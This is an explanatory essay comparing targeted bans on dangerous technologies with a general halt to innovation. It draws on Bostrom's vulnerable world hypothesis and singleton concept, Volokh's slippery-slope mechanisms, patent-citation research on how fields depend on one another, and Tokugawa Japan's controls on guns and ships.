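# Targeted bans on dangerous technologies versus a general halt to innovation

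## Banning one class of technology and halting all of it

A targeted ban forbids one dangerous kind of technology and leaves other research and development lawful. A general halt stops all technological development, whether a government orders it or a society gradually reaches it. Governments have adopted many targeted bans, such as those on chemical weapons, but none has tried a worldwide general halt. The difference matters most to people who think a future invention could wreck civilisation, because they want to prevent that invention without losing the medicines, crops and energy sources that other research will bring. Their critics doubt that anyone can do this for long, because technologies depend on one another and a ban on one may spread to related ones.

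A targeted ban prohibits a capability class, which is a group of technologies that lawmakers define by what its members can do, such as copy themselves in the wild, rather than by product or maker. Engineers could get around a ban on one named device by building a slightly different one with the same effect, but a ban on the capability covers both. The boundary of such a ban is uncertain, however, because officials must judge what a half-finished machine or a laboratory result would be able to do.

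The best-known statement of the worry behind such bans is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

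### Degrees of a ban

Bans on a technology can vary in scope, as Bostrom's nuclear examples show. In one of them, whichever superpower strikes first wins almost unharmed. A global authority could ban only the use of the weapons, leaving warheads, factories and physicists in place. It could also ban production and possession, ordering states to dismantle every warhead and sending inspectors to make sure nobody builds another. A ban on development would stop engineers from perfecting methods such as cheaper uranium enrichment, but physicists could go on studying the atom. A ban on research would stop the physicists too.

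The research ban is far more restrictive than the others. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery, and that the US government responded by outlawing nuclear physics outside secure facilities. University physics departments would have to close. Many staff and students would lose their field and speculate about the secret danger until some of them worked it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might ban the materials too, confiscating window panes and batteries and punishing possession with death. Even this ban targets only one capability, but it restricts so much lawful activity because the bomb would be so easy to make from everyday materials.

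Bans also differ in how they end. A temporary ban lapses on a set date, a conditional ban lapses once the technology passes some test, and a permanent ban never lapses. But a ban's wording does not determine how long it will last. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warned that a brief pause in building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at practically all intellectual work) could harden into a "de facto permaban". In his theoretical explanation, officials who have promised to lift a ban next year may put it off when the time comes, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks each time. Delays can continue even if officials don't change their minds in this way. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new cohort has its own reason to leave a risky cure for ageing to the next one. Competition would probably end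 such delays because some rival would go ahead, but a single dominant actor could keep delaying.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government took the country's oldest reactors offline for three months, and they never restarted. The ban lasted longer than planned but did not extend beyond nuclear power, so a ban's length and breadth need to be tracked separately. A ban can also be worded to last longer than its proponents intend. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

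### An authority that could enforce either kind

A ban with gaps leaves the dangerous work to whoever ignores it, so arguments about permanently giving up a technology tend to lead to the question of who could enforce the ban everywhere. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could stop any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic or dictatorial world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. "World authority" is a plainer name, and it also fits a global body with just enough power to enforce a ban everywhere.

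All singletons can solve global coordination problems. States that would each be safer without some weapon build it anyway because they cannot trust the others to abstain, and an authority above them can order all of them to stop. For individuals, Bostrom sketches a system in which everybody wears a camera and microphone round the neck, software scans the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Watching the entire world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the danger of tyranny, but he concludes that global coordination and surveillance together would contain most black balls and make it safe for the rest of science to continue.

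On this reasoning, people accept intense surveillance so that they can keep inventing. But the same surveillance could also enforce a general halt, perhaps more easily, because inspectors would only have to find the laboratories, without having to tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones.

A singleton could ban one class of technology or halt all of it, and nothing in the concept determines which it would do. Bostrom cautions against assuming that it would behave like a large bureaucracy, rigid and eager to expand its powers; it might do no more than guarantee security in the background. Today, a state that stagnates may lose ground to competitors or lose people to emigration, and foreign inventions reach it anyway. A singleton would have no other states around it to correct its mistakes in these ways. With good enough security technology, it might also be perpetually stable, so a mistake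 about how much to forbid could last as long as the singleton did.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". This implies that a ban on one class of technology could not last forever while everything else advanced, at least for important capabilities.

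The words "important basic" limit the conjecture, and looser versions drop them. The EA Forum Wiki's *Technological completion conjecture* (2023), for instance, covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's version concerns what people become able to do, which they may achieve by any of several routes. A government could suppress one design of enrichment machine forever without contradicting the conjecture, provided that somebody could still enrich uranium cheaply in another way.

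The argument for the conjecture relies on those other routes. Funders can decide which capabilities come first, but if they neglect one, general progress will eventually open an indirect path to it or make the direct path so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a large box. The way someone pours the sand affects where the piles rise first, but the box fills if they pour enough.

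Many bans are compatible with the conjecture. It has no deadline, so no temporary ban can contradict it. Obtaining a capability does not mean using it, so a permanent ban on use does not contradict it either, nor does a world authority that keeps a small stock of the forbidden weapons. Only a permanent ban on research or development conflicts with it, and only if the ban covers an important basic capability that some possible technology could supply.

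A ban that permanently kept humanity from a technology it could have developed, while other research continued, would refute Bostrom's conjecture. The conjecture applies as long as research efforts in general do not cease, so it still applies when they cease only within the banned class. Among the ways the conjecture could be false, Bostrom lists a technology that people could have developed but never do, although efforts continue elsewhere. If a local halt were enough to make the condition fail, the conjecture would lose most of its content, because almost any capability that humanity never gained would count as one on which efforts had ceased.

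The more serious difficulty is whether the ban could last. If general progress keeps making the forbidden capability easier to reach, the authority has to catch smaller and smaller efforts, using ever stricter surveillance or ever earlier intervention. It could succeed, which would make the conjecture false, or fail, in which case somebody would obtain the capability. It could also restrict so much of the surrounding science that development effectively ceased. That would not disprove the conjecture, which applies only while development continues, but it would turn the targeted ban into a general halt. The conjecture does not establish which outcome is most likely, and Bostrom leaves room for exceptions to it.

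### Permanent stagnation and limited curtailment

Deliberately giving up a line of technology is called relinquishment. It can be broad, covering a whole field, or fine-grained, covering only the dangerous part. Before Bostrom, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued over relinquishment in the case of self-replicating machines. Bostrom calls relinquishing all technology "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and organisational techniques as technology, so a complete stop would require something close to the end of inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is hardly realistic. He adds that a complete stop would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that either wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. This catastrophe is called permanent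 stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology much further.

Bostrom's 2009 essay explains why such a stop would be hard to bring about. Enough people would have to turn against innovation to overcome its momentum, and they would have to impose the decision on every country and underground group. The policy would then have to last for tens of thousands of years or more. The means of imposing it, such as global surveillance or mind control, must also not change human life so deeply that the result no longer counts as standing still. Bostrom nonetheless allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he had described one such route, where a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world and permanently halts progress. He judged outcomes of this kind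 much less probable than sudden extinction.

*Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that most ethical views give priority to preventing extinction, while how bad stagnation is depends on what one thinks a desirable future contains and how much one values it. This is a fair objection to the label "existential risk", and it weakens the case against a general halt for anyone content with roughly the present level of technology, but it doesn't make a halt more feasible.

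Banning a single class of technology can also mean giving up a great deal, if that class is important enough. In the simplest model in his 2026 paper, Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The calculation ignores all future generations and compares launching at once with never launching. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes on AI risk, called the paper's accelerationist position abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* he described the shock it gave people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. One can reject the 97 per cent and still accept the narrower point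 that a permanent ban on even one technology gives up benefits.

None of this is an argument against limited curtailments, which Bostrom endorsed in 2019. His example was laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with lasers. Bombs are hard to make mainly because weapons-grade material is hard to produce, and a process that needed less energy or a smaller building would make it easier. He thought slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that risk. It is a good example because the class of technology is small, the danger is specific and the lost benefit is modest, though few other candidates for a ban seem to meet all three conditions.

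In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gave up on relinquishment too quickly. He compares the problem to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines but not to a mechanic who knows which parts do what. Researchers should likewise map the "tech tree", the structure of which technologies lead to which, so that they can identify the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. The criticism is partly mistaken, since Bostrom dismissed only the general form of relinquishment, but the proposal addresses a real weakness of targeted bans, because nobody can ban a class of technology without knowing where it lies. It is doubtful that anyone can draw the map. The methods Ćirković cites from the aerospace industry rank alternatives that engineers can already describe, and his main reply to sceptics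 is that experts have often called feasible things impossible. A good map would also help malicious readers find dangerous technologies. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, faced this dilemma on a smaller scale, since he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why.

### Delaying and forbidding

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against it. Much of this involves no ban. Someone who believes that humanity will eventually develop every possible technology can still accept the principle, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. A vaccine platform is more useful if it exists before an engineered pathogen than if it comes after. If a dangerous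 technology arrives later, the world may also be better able to cope with it.

Delaying a technology requires much less than prohibiting it. Delay needs neither a world authority nor perfect compliance, and a single funder or researcher can contribute to it. Bostrom advises funders and researchers to avoid work on laser isotope separation and bioweapons, to think twice before accelerating tools such as DNA synthesis machines that would make dangerous work easier, and to favour protective work such as detecting disease outbreaks. This advice assumes that people can roughly guess where a line of research will lead. To reflect this, Bostrom gives the balls in his urn of possible inventions textures that hint at their colour, and joins some with elastic bands so that pulling one out drags others along.

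Laser enrichment has advanced slowly, but not because of a ban. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Global Laser Enrichment received a licence in 2012 for a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, and gave it up in January 2021 during a change of owners. Nuclear News' *GLE completes Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility license application* (2025) reported that the company had filed the last part of an application for a plant at Paducah, which the NRC was still reviewing in March 2026. The delay has lasted more than a decade, and approval from one regulator could end it.

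A delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. Bostrom concedes that differential development cannot solve a vulnerability that persists because protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or because the attacker keeps the advantage even once technology is mature. In those cases, slowing the research only postpones the danger, and humanity would need either a permanent ban or enough policing and global governance to live with the technology once it arrived.

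## How a narrow ban could become a general halt

Critics of permanent bans think that a ban would have to widen to hold as the science around it changes. If officials who take the original ban seriously forbid or discourage a little more each time they find it hard to enforce, these steps could eventually add up to a general halt, even if no government had wanted or proposed one.

Lawyers call this pattern a slippery slope. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines it as any case where a decision that someone finds appealing makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that person opposes. A clear line between the two decisions is not enough to prevent this. Supporters of a ban on self-copying weapons may easily tell such weapons apart from vaccines, but later legislators, judges and voters will decide where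 the line goes. Volokh took his examples from gun registration, policing and drug laws, so applying them to science takes some guesswork.

A ban on a class of capabilities could spread in five ways. Officials may extend it upstream to lawful work that leads to the banned capability, or tighten its numerical threshold as progress makes that capability easier to achieve. Researchers may avoid lawful work near the line (the chilling effect). The enforcing body may widen its own remit (mandate growth). Other fields may slow down because they lose a tool they need, even if the ban itself never changes.

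### Enforcing the ban at earlier steps

Bostrom's urn of inventions helps explain why a ban can extend upstream to the technologies that lead to the banned one. He pictures inventions as balls, some of them joined by elastic bands, and the urn as a tube, because some inventions have to come before others. An authority that wants to prevent one invention therefore has to watch the inventions linked to it. It could wait until somebody has nearly built the banned technology, but a self-replicating weapon would need to escape only once, so inspectors have good reason to step in earlier.

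How early the police must intervene depends on how many violations the authority can tolerate. A city can tolerate some illegal parking, but not acts of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act however severe the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Punishing them afterwards would protect nobody, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. The earliest preparations for a weapon often look like ordinary laboratory work.

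Voters may support the extension even if they disliked the original ban. Volokh imagines a series of votes on marijuana in which any change in the law needs 55 per cent. A harshly enforced ban would get only 50 per cent if proposed first, and would fail. A lightly enforced ban gets 60 per cent and passes, but people flout it. A fifth of the voters had wanted marijuana to stay legal, but they think open contempt for the law is worse than strictness, so they now vote for harsh enforcement, which passes with 60 per cent. A later proposal to make marijuana legal again gets only 50 per cent and fails, although nobody has changed their mind at any stage. Scientists who thought a technology ban unnecessary might likewise prefer a strict ban to one that only honest laboratories obey.

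A ban can also widen through threshold tightening, in which officials repeatedly lower a numerical limit. Suppose that a dangerous device needs 1,000 units of some controlled material, and that progress halves the requirement every two years. Officials who set the limit at 1,000 units would have to lower it to about one unit within twenty years. The ban would then cover everyone who needs between one and 1,000 units for a harmless purpose, even though no single change more than halved the limit. AI raises a similar problem because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

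Volokh explains why small steps meet little resistance. Voters and legislators have limited time, so they ignore modest changes or defer to experts, and they tend to see people who fight each one as extremists. Journalists would rather cover a new restriction than the sixth or seventh in a series. Supporters can also present each step as closing a loophole. But a lower limit does little harm if the same progress lets hospitals and factories manage with less of the material. It does damage when lawful users still need as much as before while the weapon-maker needs less.

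### Lawful work that nobody dares to do

A ban can discourage research that it does not forbid. A laboratory may have a lawful project worth *V* but face a chance *q* that officials will wrongly treat it as a breach and impose a penalty *P*. If the laboratory weighs only expected gains and losses, it will drop the project when *q* × *P* is greater than *V*. If the project is worth $1 million and the penalty is $200 million, any chance above half a per cent is enough. Bans on catastrophic technologies would probably carry very heavy penalties, so even a slightly vague boundary could deter a lot of lawful work. This problem is hard to avoid because the boundary of a capability class is uncertain.

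The easiest way for officials to make the line clearer is to broaden the ban. Volokh notes that rules requiring careful judgement in every case take a lot of work to apply and produce errors, which can push courts towards a simpler, broader rule. A ban on all work with a certain group of organisms is easier to understand than a ban on work that might make them dangerous, but it rules out more harmless experiments. Officials could instead add a carve-out, an explicit exemption for named activities. This gives researchers certainty without widening the ban, but it helps only with activities that somebody thought of in advance.

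The research lost to the chilling effect is hard to measure, since nobody counts the experiments that scientists never proposed. Volokh warns that people often credit a law with whatever good follows it, especially when the benefits are visible and the harms are spread out. A ban on a civilisation-destroying weapon would be particularly hard to evaluate, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean that the ban worked or that it was unnecessary. Its supporters can present each year without a catastrophe as a reason to extend it.

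### An inspectorate that finds more to inspect

Volokh uses another imaginary vote to show how a limited power can make a larger one cheaper. A city is considering street cameras. A fifth of its voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras if the police erase the tapes quickly and do not use face recognition, and three fifths want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. In each group that wants cameras, 30 per cent oppose the plan because of its price. The full system would get only 42 per cent of the vote, but the modest one passes with 56 per cent. A few years later the city has already paid for the cameras, so price is no longer an objection and the full system passes with 60 per cent. The voters who wanted only the modest system have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

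Setting up an inspectorate with access to every biology laboratory would take money and a political fight. Once it existed, forbidding another class of research would only require adding it to the list of banned research. Volokh advises people considering a new government power to ask what information, tools, experience and legal authority it would provide, and what else those would make easier. He adds that a new agency's employees and beneficiaries have a stake in its growth.

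People outside the agency may also want the ban to grow. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, warns that people who fear for their jobs or prefer things as they are could take over a ban that others adopted for safety. It also notes that rules can become so strict that they amount to a ban even though the activity remains legal, as some say happened to nuclear power in the United States.

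Bostrom argues for policing strong enough to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and for institutions that can settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. His reasoning does not support a wider mandate, such as a general halt to innovation. But an authority with cameras round everybody's neck would have the means to enforce one, and he quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle. He also suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency, which would make the mandate especially easy to widen.

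### How much fields depend on one another

Even a ban that never expanded would slow other fields if they relied on the forbidden technology. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) measures how much progress in one field depends on progress in others, using 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the citations show which fields supply ideas to which.

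The economists started from a simple model:

Δ*N* = α*MN*

Here *N* lists the stock of knowledge in each field, Δ*N* lists the new ideas each field produces, and α sets the overall scale. *M* is a table of how much each field draws on every field, including itself. Its entries would all be equal if the fields shared a single pool of knowledge, and only the entries linking a field to itself would be nonzero if each field built only on its own past work. Earlier studies had mostly assumed one of these extremes.

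Acemoglu and colleagues filled in the table by counting citations between fields from 1975 to 1994, including how many years each field took to pick up ideas from the others. They then used the number of patents that the supplying, or upstream, fields had produced in the previous ten years to predict patenting in each field from 1995 to 2004. Their main calculations left out a field's citations to itself, because a field can do well for many years in a row for reasons unrelated to what it learned earlier.

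Their predictions were good. Across 36 broad fields, 10 per cent more expected patenting went with about 8 per cent more actual patenting, and upstream work explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting levels. Upstream work explained so much partly because large fields tend to stay large. When the economists compared each field with its own long-run average and removed changes common to all fields, upstream work explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation. In the same comparison across 353 narrower patent classes, 10 per cent more expected patenting went with only 3 to 4 per cent more actual patenting.

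For example, chemical coatings had a similar patenting rate to nuclear and X-ray technology from 1975 to 1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside ideas from electrical measurement, and coatings drew a similar share from a miscellaneous group of chemical technologies. That chemical group grew much faster than electrical measurement over the next decade, and after 1995 patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

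If a government shut down an upstream field, these results suggest that the fields depending on it would slow down by different amounts, possibly years later. Most patents cite earlier work in their own field, and the link to other fields is strong for the ten most important upstream classes and weakens after that. Drugs attract a lot of public attention but are at the edge of the network, while electrical devices and materials processing are closer to the middle. A ban on one way of making drugs would probably do less harm to other fields than a ban on a general method of handling materials.

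The network also changes slowly. Its links in one decade have a correlation above 0.9 with those in the next, and above 0.8 with those twenty years later. An authority could therefore use a map of it to estimate how much innovation a ban would prevent, although the map would not show where undiscovered dangers are.

Acemoglu and colleagues did not study bans. The linked fields they studied may also grow together because something else helps both of them. To test for this, they compared how well a technology's progress was predicted by growth in the fields that supply it and by growth in the fields that use it, and the supplying fields were clearly the better predictor. Their results held when they dropped any one field, but depended on keeping at least some of the computing and communications fields. They also left open whether major breakthroughs follow the same pattern as ordinary inventions,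 and a ban on a dangerous capability would often be meant to prevent a major breakthrough.

### What a ban on one field does to two others

An invented example shows how a loss can spread. Fields A, B and C each make 1 unit of progress a year through their own effort. B also gains 0.3 of A's progress and 0.1 of C's, and C gains 0.4 of B's. So:

B = 1 + 0.3A + 0.1C

C = 1 + 0.4B

With A at 1, substituting the second equation into the first gives B = 1.4 + 0.04B, so B produces 1.46 units and C produces 1.58. If a government bans A and its researchers stop working, the equation becomes B = 1.1 + 0.04B, and B falls to 1.15. C doesn't use A directly, but it falls to 1.46 because it depends on B.

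| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| A banned, its effort lost | 0 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| A banned, half its effort moved to B and half to C | 0 | 1.72 | 2.19 |

The last row gives the opposite result. If A's researchers move to the other two fields and are just as productive there, B and C advance faster than before the ban, and the combined output of all three fields falls only slightly, from 4.04 units to 3.91. If the movers split equally between B and C, C returns to its old pace once 17 per cent of A's effort has moved, and B once 55 per cent has.

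Real researchers cannot switch fields so easily, and some would retire or emigrate. Neighbouring laboratories might also be afraid to hire those who knew most about the forbidden work, and this chilling effect would make the loss of input worse. The example also assumes that B can manage without A. If B needed A's instruments for every experiment, as much of biology needs microscopes, a ban on A could stop B altogether, and extra staff would not help. A ban on a single ordinary field would therefore probably slow the others without halting them, but a ban on a tool that most fields need could come much closer to a general halt.

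### Why other countries might not carry on

If one country banned too much, others could continue the research, hire its scientists and sell it the results. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked why this does not always happen. If American rules held back a technology, dozens of other countries should have been keener to pursue it, but most copied American rules on aircraft. Most also copied the American system for allocating radio frequencies, which Hanson considers worse than the earlier property rights. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, health authorities in most countries switched to similar policies within weeks, although Hanson saw no strong new evidence for the change.

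He explains that influential people around the world talk to one another and form a consensus, which regulators follow because they will get more blame for a failure if they acted differently from everybody else. He compares this to a band of foragers settling a dispute by gossip, without formal rules. He added a suggestion from the economist John Nye that only a few countries can work on a technology in its early years, so cautious regulators elsewhere later adopt those countries' rules as the standard. On this account, a ban could spread worldwide without a world authority, leaving no country to show that the banned research was safe.

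Hanson's examples are all cases in which countries converged, but in other cases they diverged. Sweden did not impose a general lockdown in 2020. He wrote that every country had rejected trials that deliberately infect volunteers with the Covid-19 virus, but British researchers ran one in 2021. France kept its nuclear reactors while Germany closed its own. Some of his readers objected that rules on aircraft may converge because investigators learn similar lessons from crashes. Another reader argued in his favour that a disaster puts pressure on regulators who were too lax, but those who were too strict face nothing similar.

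The consensus can also change. Hanson observed that policy varies much more over time than between countries, so if influential people changed their minds, they might lift a ban everywhere at about the same time. A consensus may also fail if the rewards for breaking it are large enough. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares the problem to tax havens, which survive repeated international efforts to abolish them because each one profits from staying open. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI could gain far more. The writer concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he is uncertain. If he is right, only a world authority, not Hanson's loose network of regulators, could sustain a general halt against strong economic pressure.

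### Fear as a route to a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe could bring such an authority to power. In an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, takes over the world without a convincing explanation of how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation, because a leader can now win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering peace and safety.

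Thiel developed the idea in a series of lectures in 2025. In the first, on 15 September, he called the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to recordings quoted by SpaceDaily. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second he named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among people who "argue for world government to stop science".

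In the interview, Thiel misdescribed Bostrom, who opposes a general halt and leaves open whether a world government would be worth its dangers. Thiel also said Bostrom wanted to force people into less diverse views, so that no scientist would develop a forbidden technology. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom does consider changing people's preferences, but concludes that this could offer only very partial protection.

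Thiel's argument is stronger when he describes enforcement. He told the Hoover Institution that stopping people from programming a forbidden AI would in some sense require an authority to monitor every keystroke, and that an institution able to do that could control the whole world. He compared the result to an East Germany that nobody could leave. He also argued that a halt might preserve itself. In an economy that does not grow, one person can gain only at another's expense, so politics becomes nastier and government more autocratic. An autocratic government would then find it easier to keep the halt in place.

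History gives less support to Thiel's claim about fear. Bostrom points out that both superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, each followed a world war. On that evidence, an actual catastrophe is more likely than a warning to make states give up power, and even after the world wars they gave up little. Thiel thinks people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because almost nobody worries about a world state. That may be a good reason to study the danger, but it does not show that the danger is large.

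### An authority without rivals

One of the strongest arguments against a world authority comes from Bostrom himself. If such an authority stagnated, it would have no rivals to overtake or correct it, and reformers could not point to a better society abroad. He later added that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Officials who banned too much research would normally find out when another country did the same research safely. Under a world authority, no other country could do that research, so officials would not have this evidence of their mistake.

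Hanson has a related worry about governments that work well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he reasons that a badly run world government probably would not last long. He sees more danger in a very effective one that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content. It could prevent rivals from emerging while civilisation declined comfortably towards extinction. He has in mind futarchy, his own proposal, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that if several societies had governments this effective, those with better goals could pull ahead of the rest, which could not happen under a single authority.

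Bostrom denies that a singleton must be rigid or expansionist. He replies that it could contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and could deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions to reduce the danger of stagnation. His reply shows that a targeted ban under a world authority is possible, but not that it is likely. An authority set up in the near future to enforce a ban would need human officials, who could bring the usual bureaucratic habits with them.

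Diversity among regions would also help less with the ban than with other policies. If every region had to obey the same prohibition, none could show that it was too broad. But the most permissive region might release the weapon if each could draw its own line. As a compromise, the authority could ban a small core of activities everywhere and let regions set their own rules for related research. Regions with looser rules would then provide evidence about how much caution was necessary, although some of that evidence might come from accidents.

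### What could keep a ban narrow

Volokh does not think every limited measure leads to an extreme one. If 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want cameras without face recognition and 30 per cent want the full system, the moderates decide the outcome. They can vote with the enthusiasts to install cameras and later with the opponents to prevent face recognition. A narrow ban would spread only if enough people like the middle position least, change their minds after the first step, or stop paying attention. Volokh also warns that people may reject a good measure because they fear what might follow. If a narrow ban would prevent a disaster, this mistake could do great harm.

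Volokh proposes several safeguards against slippery slopes. Legislators can couple a measure with assurances that they will not go further, or make the next step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that do not work with face-recognition software. Similarly, an inspectorate for one class of weapon could use detectors that respond only to that class. Constitutional rights can also make limited restrictions easier to adopt, because people who trust the courts to block the extreme version have less reason to oppose the moderate one. He thinks the US Constitution slowed the growth of federal power but did not stop it. Constitutional limits would be weakest under a singleton. By definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, so a court could restrain it only while it chose to obey.

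The reasons legislators give for a ban also affect how far it spreads. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in law and policy, emphasises that one decision usually leads to another through the justification people give for it. If a government bans a technology because it "could contribute to catastrophe", that reason would also apply to much of chemistry, biology and computing. If the government bans a machine because the machine can copy itself outside the laboratory, the reason applies to few other things, but a later official may still adopt the broader reason.

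Some bans have stayed narrow without any of these safeguards. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that societies ban products such as leaded petrol and asbestos but not the basic research behind them. Both products are easy to identify, and the world can survive some illegal use, so inspectors have little reason to interfere with chemists. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous. Nielsen recounts how the American weapons designer Ted Taylor alarmed the writer John McPhee by explaining how simple it would be for somebody with plutonium to build a crude bomb. But plutonium is hard to make and governments control it closely, so they can concentrate on the material and leave most physicists alone.

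Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology. Governments could require researchers to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. This would extend control to lawful work, but researchers could still do that work under supervision. The arrangement depends on having a scarce material or machine to control. If a dangerous technology needed only common materials and a piece of knowledge, governments would have to restrict the knowledge. Nielsen says this possibility has led him to doubt whether open and aggressive basic research should continue forever.

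## Tokugawa Japan: bans on guns and ships, and an edict against new products

The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, had few outside competitors for more than two centuries, so their rule is a partial test of what happens to narrow bans when a government has little to fear from abroad. They came to power through civil war and wanted to prevent another. Their government, the shogunate, licensed guns, restricted large ships and censored foreign books. In 1721 it also issued an edict against new products that, taken literally, ordered something close to a general halt to innovation.

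### Guns, ships and foreign books

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30 per cent of Japanese armies. The first Tokugawa shogun, Ieyasu, needed guns himself but did not want the lords he had defeated to rearm, so he controlled who could make them.

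In 1607 the shogunate concentrated authorised production of guns and gunpowder at Nagahama, in central Japan. Smiths there could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting it to the capital, Edo (now Tokyo). *Innovation and Incentives in Japan* (Aoki, 2007) describes how Ieyasu gave the four master smiths of Kunitomo, the gun-making village there, an official title but forbade them to leave, which also kept other regions from copying their techniques. The shogunate eventually paid smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would not need to sell guns illegally. By 1632 it had appointed similar officials to oversee gunpowder and ammunition.

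Large ships worried the shogunate because a lord could use them to trade for weapons or move an army. In 1635 it banned lords from building ships that could carry more than 500 *koku* of rice, about 75 tonnes. It exempted merchant ships three years later, but by then it had forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad, so shipbuilders had little reason to design for the open sea. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki.

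Book censorship targeted Christianity. From 1630 officials kept out Chinese works by Jesuit missionaries, including some on astronomy and mathematics. The shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban in 1720. Japanese scholars developed science of their own, which the conventional story leaves out. In that story, science stagnated until 1720, and young scholars then spread "Dutch learning" across the country. The Japan Times' *History of homegrown Japanese science finally adds up* (2003) questions this story.

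### Did Japan give up the gun?

The best-known account of these controls is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. According to a Kirkus review that year, Japanese gunsmiths had improved the musket within a decade or two, adding, for example, a waterproof cover for firing in the rain, and by 1575 the gun had beaten the sword. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. Perrin's evidence seemed to prove that a society could abandon a superior weapon. An essay from the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, describes the hope that Japan's experiment could be a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

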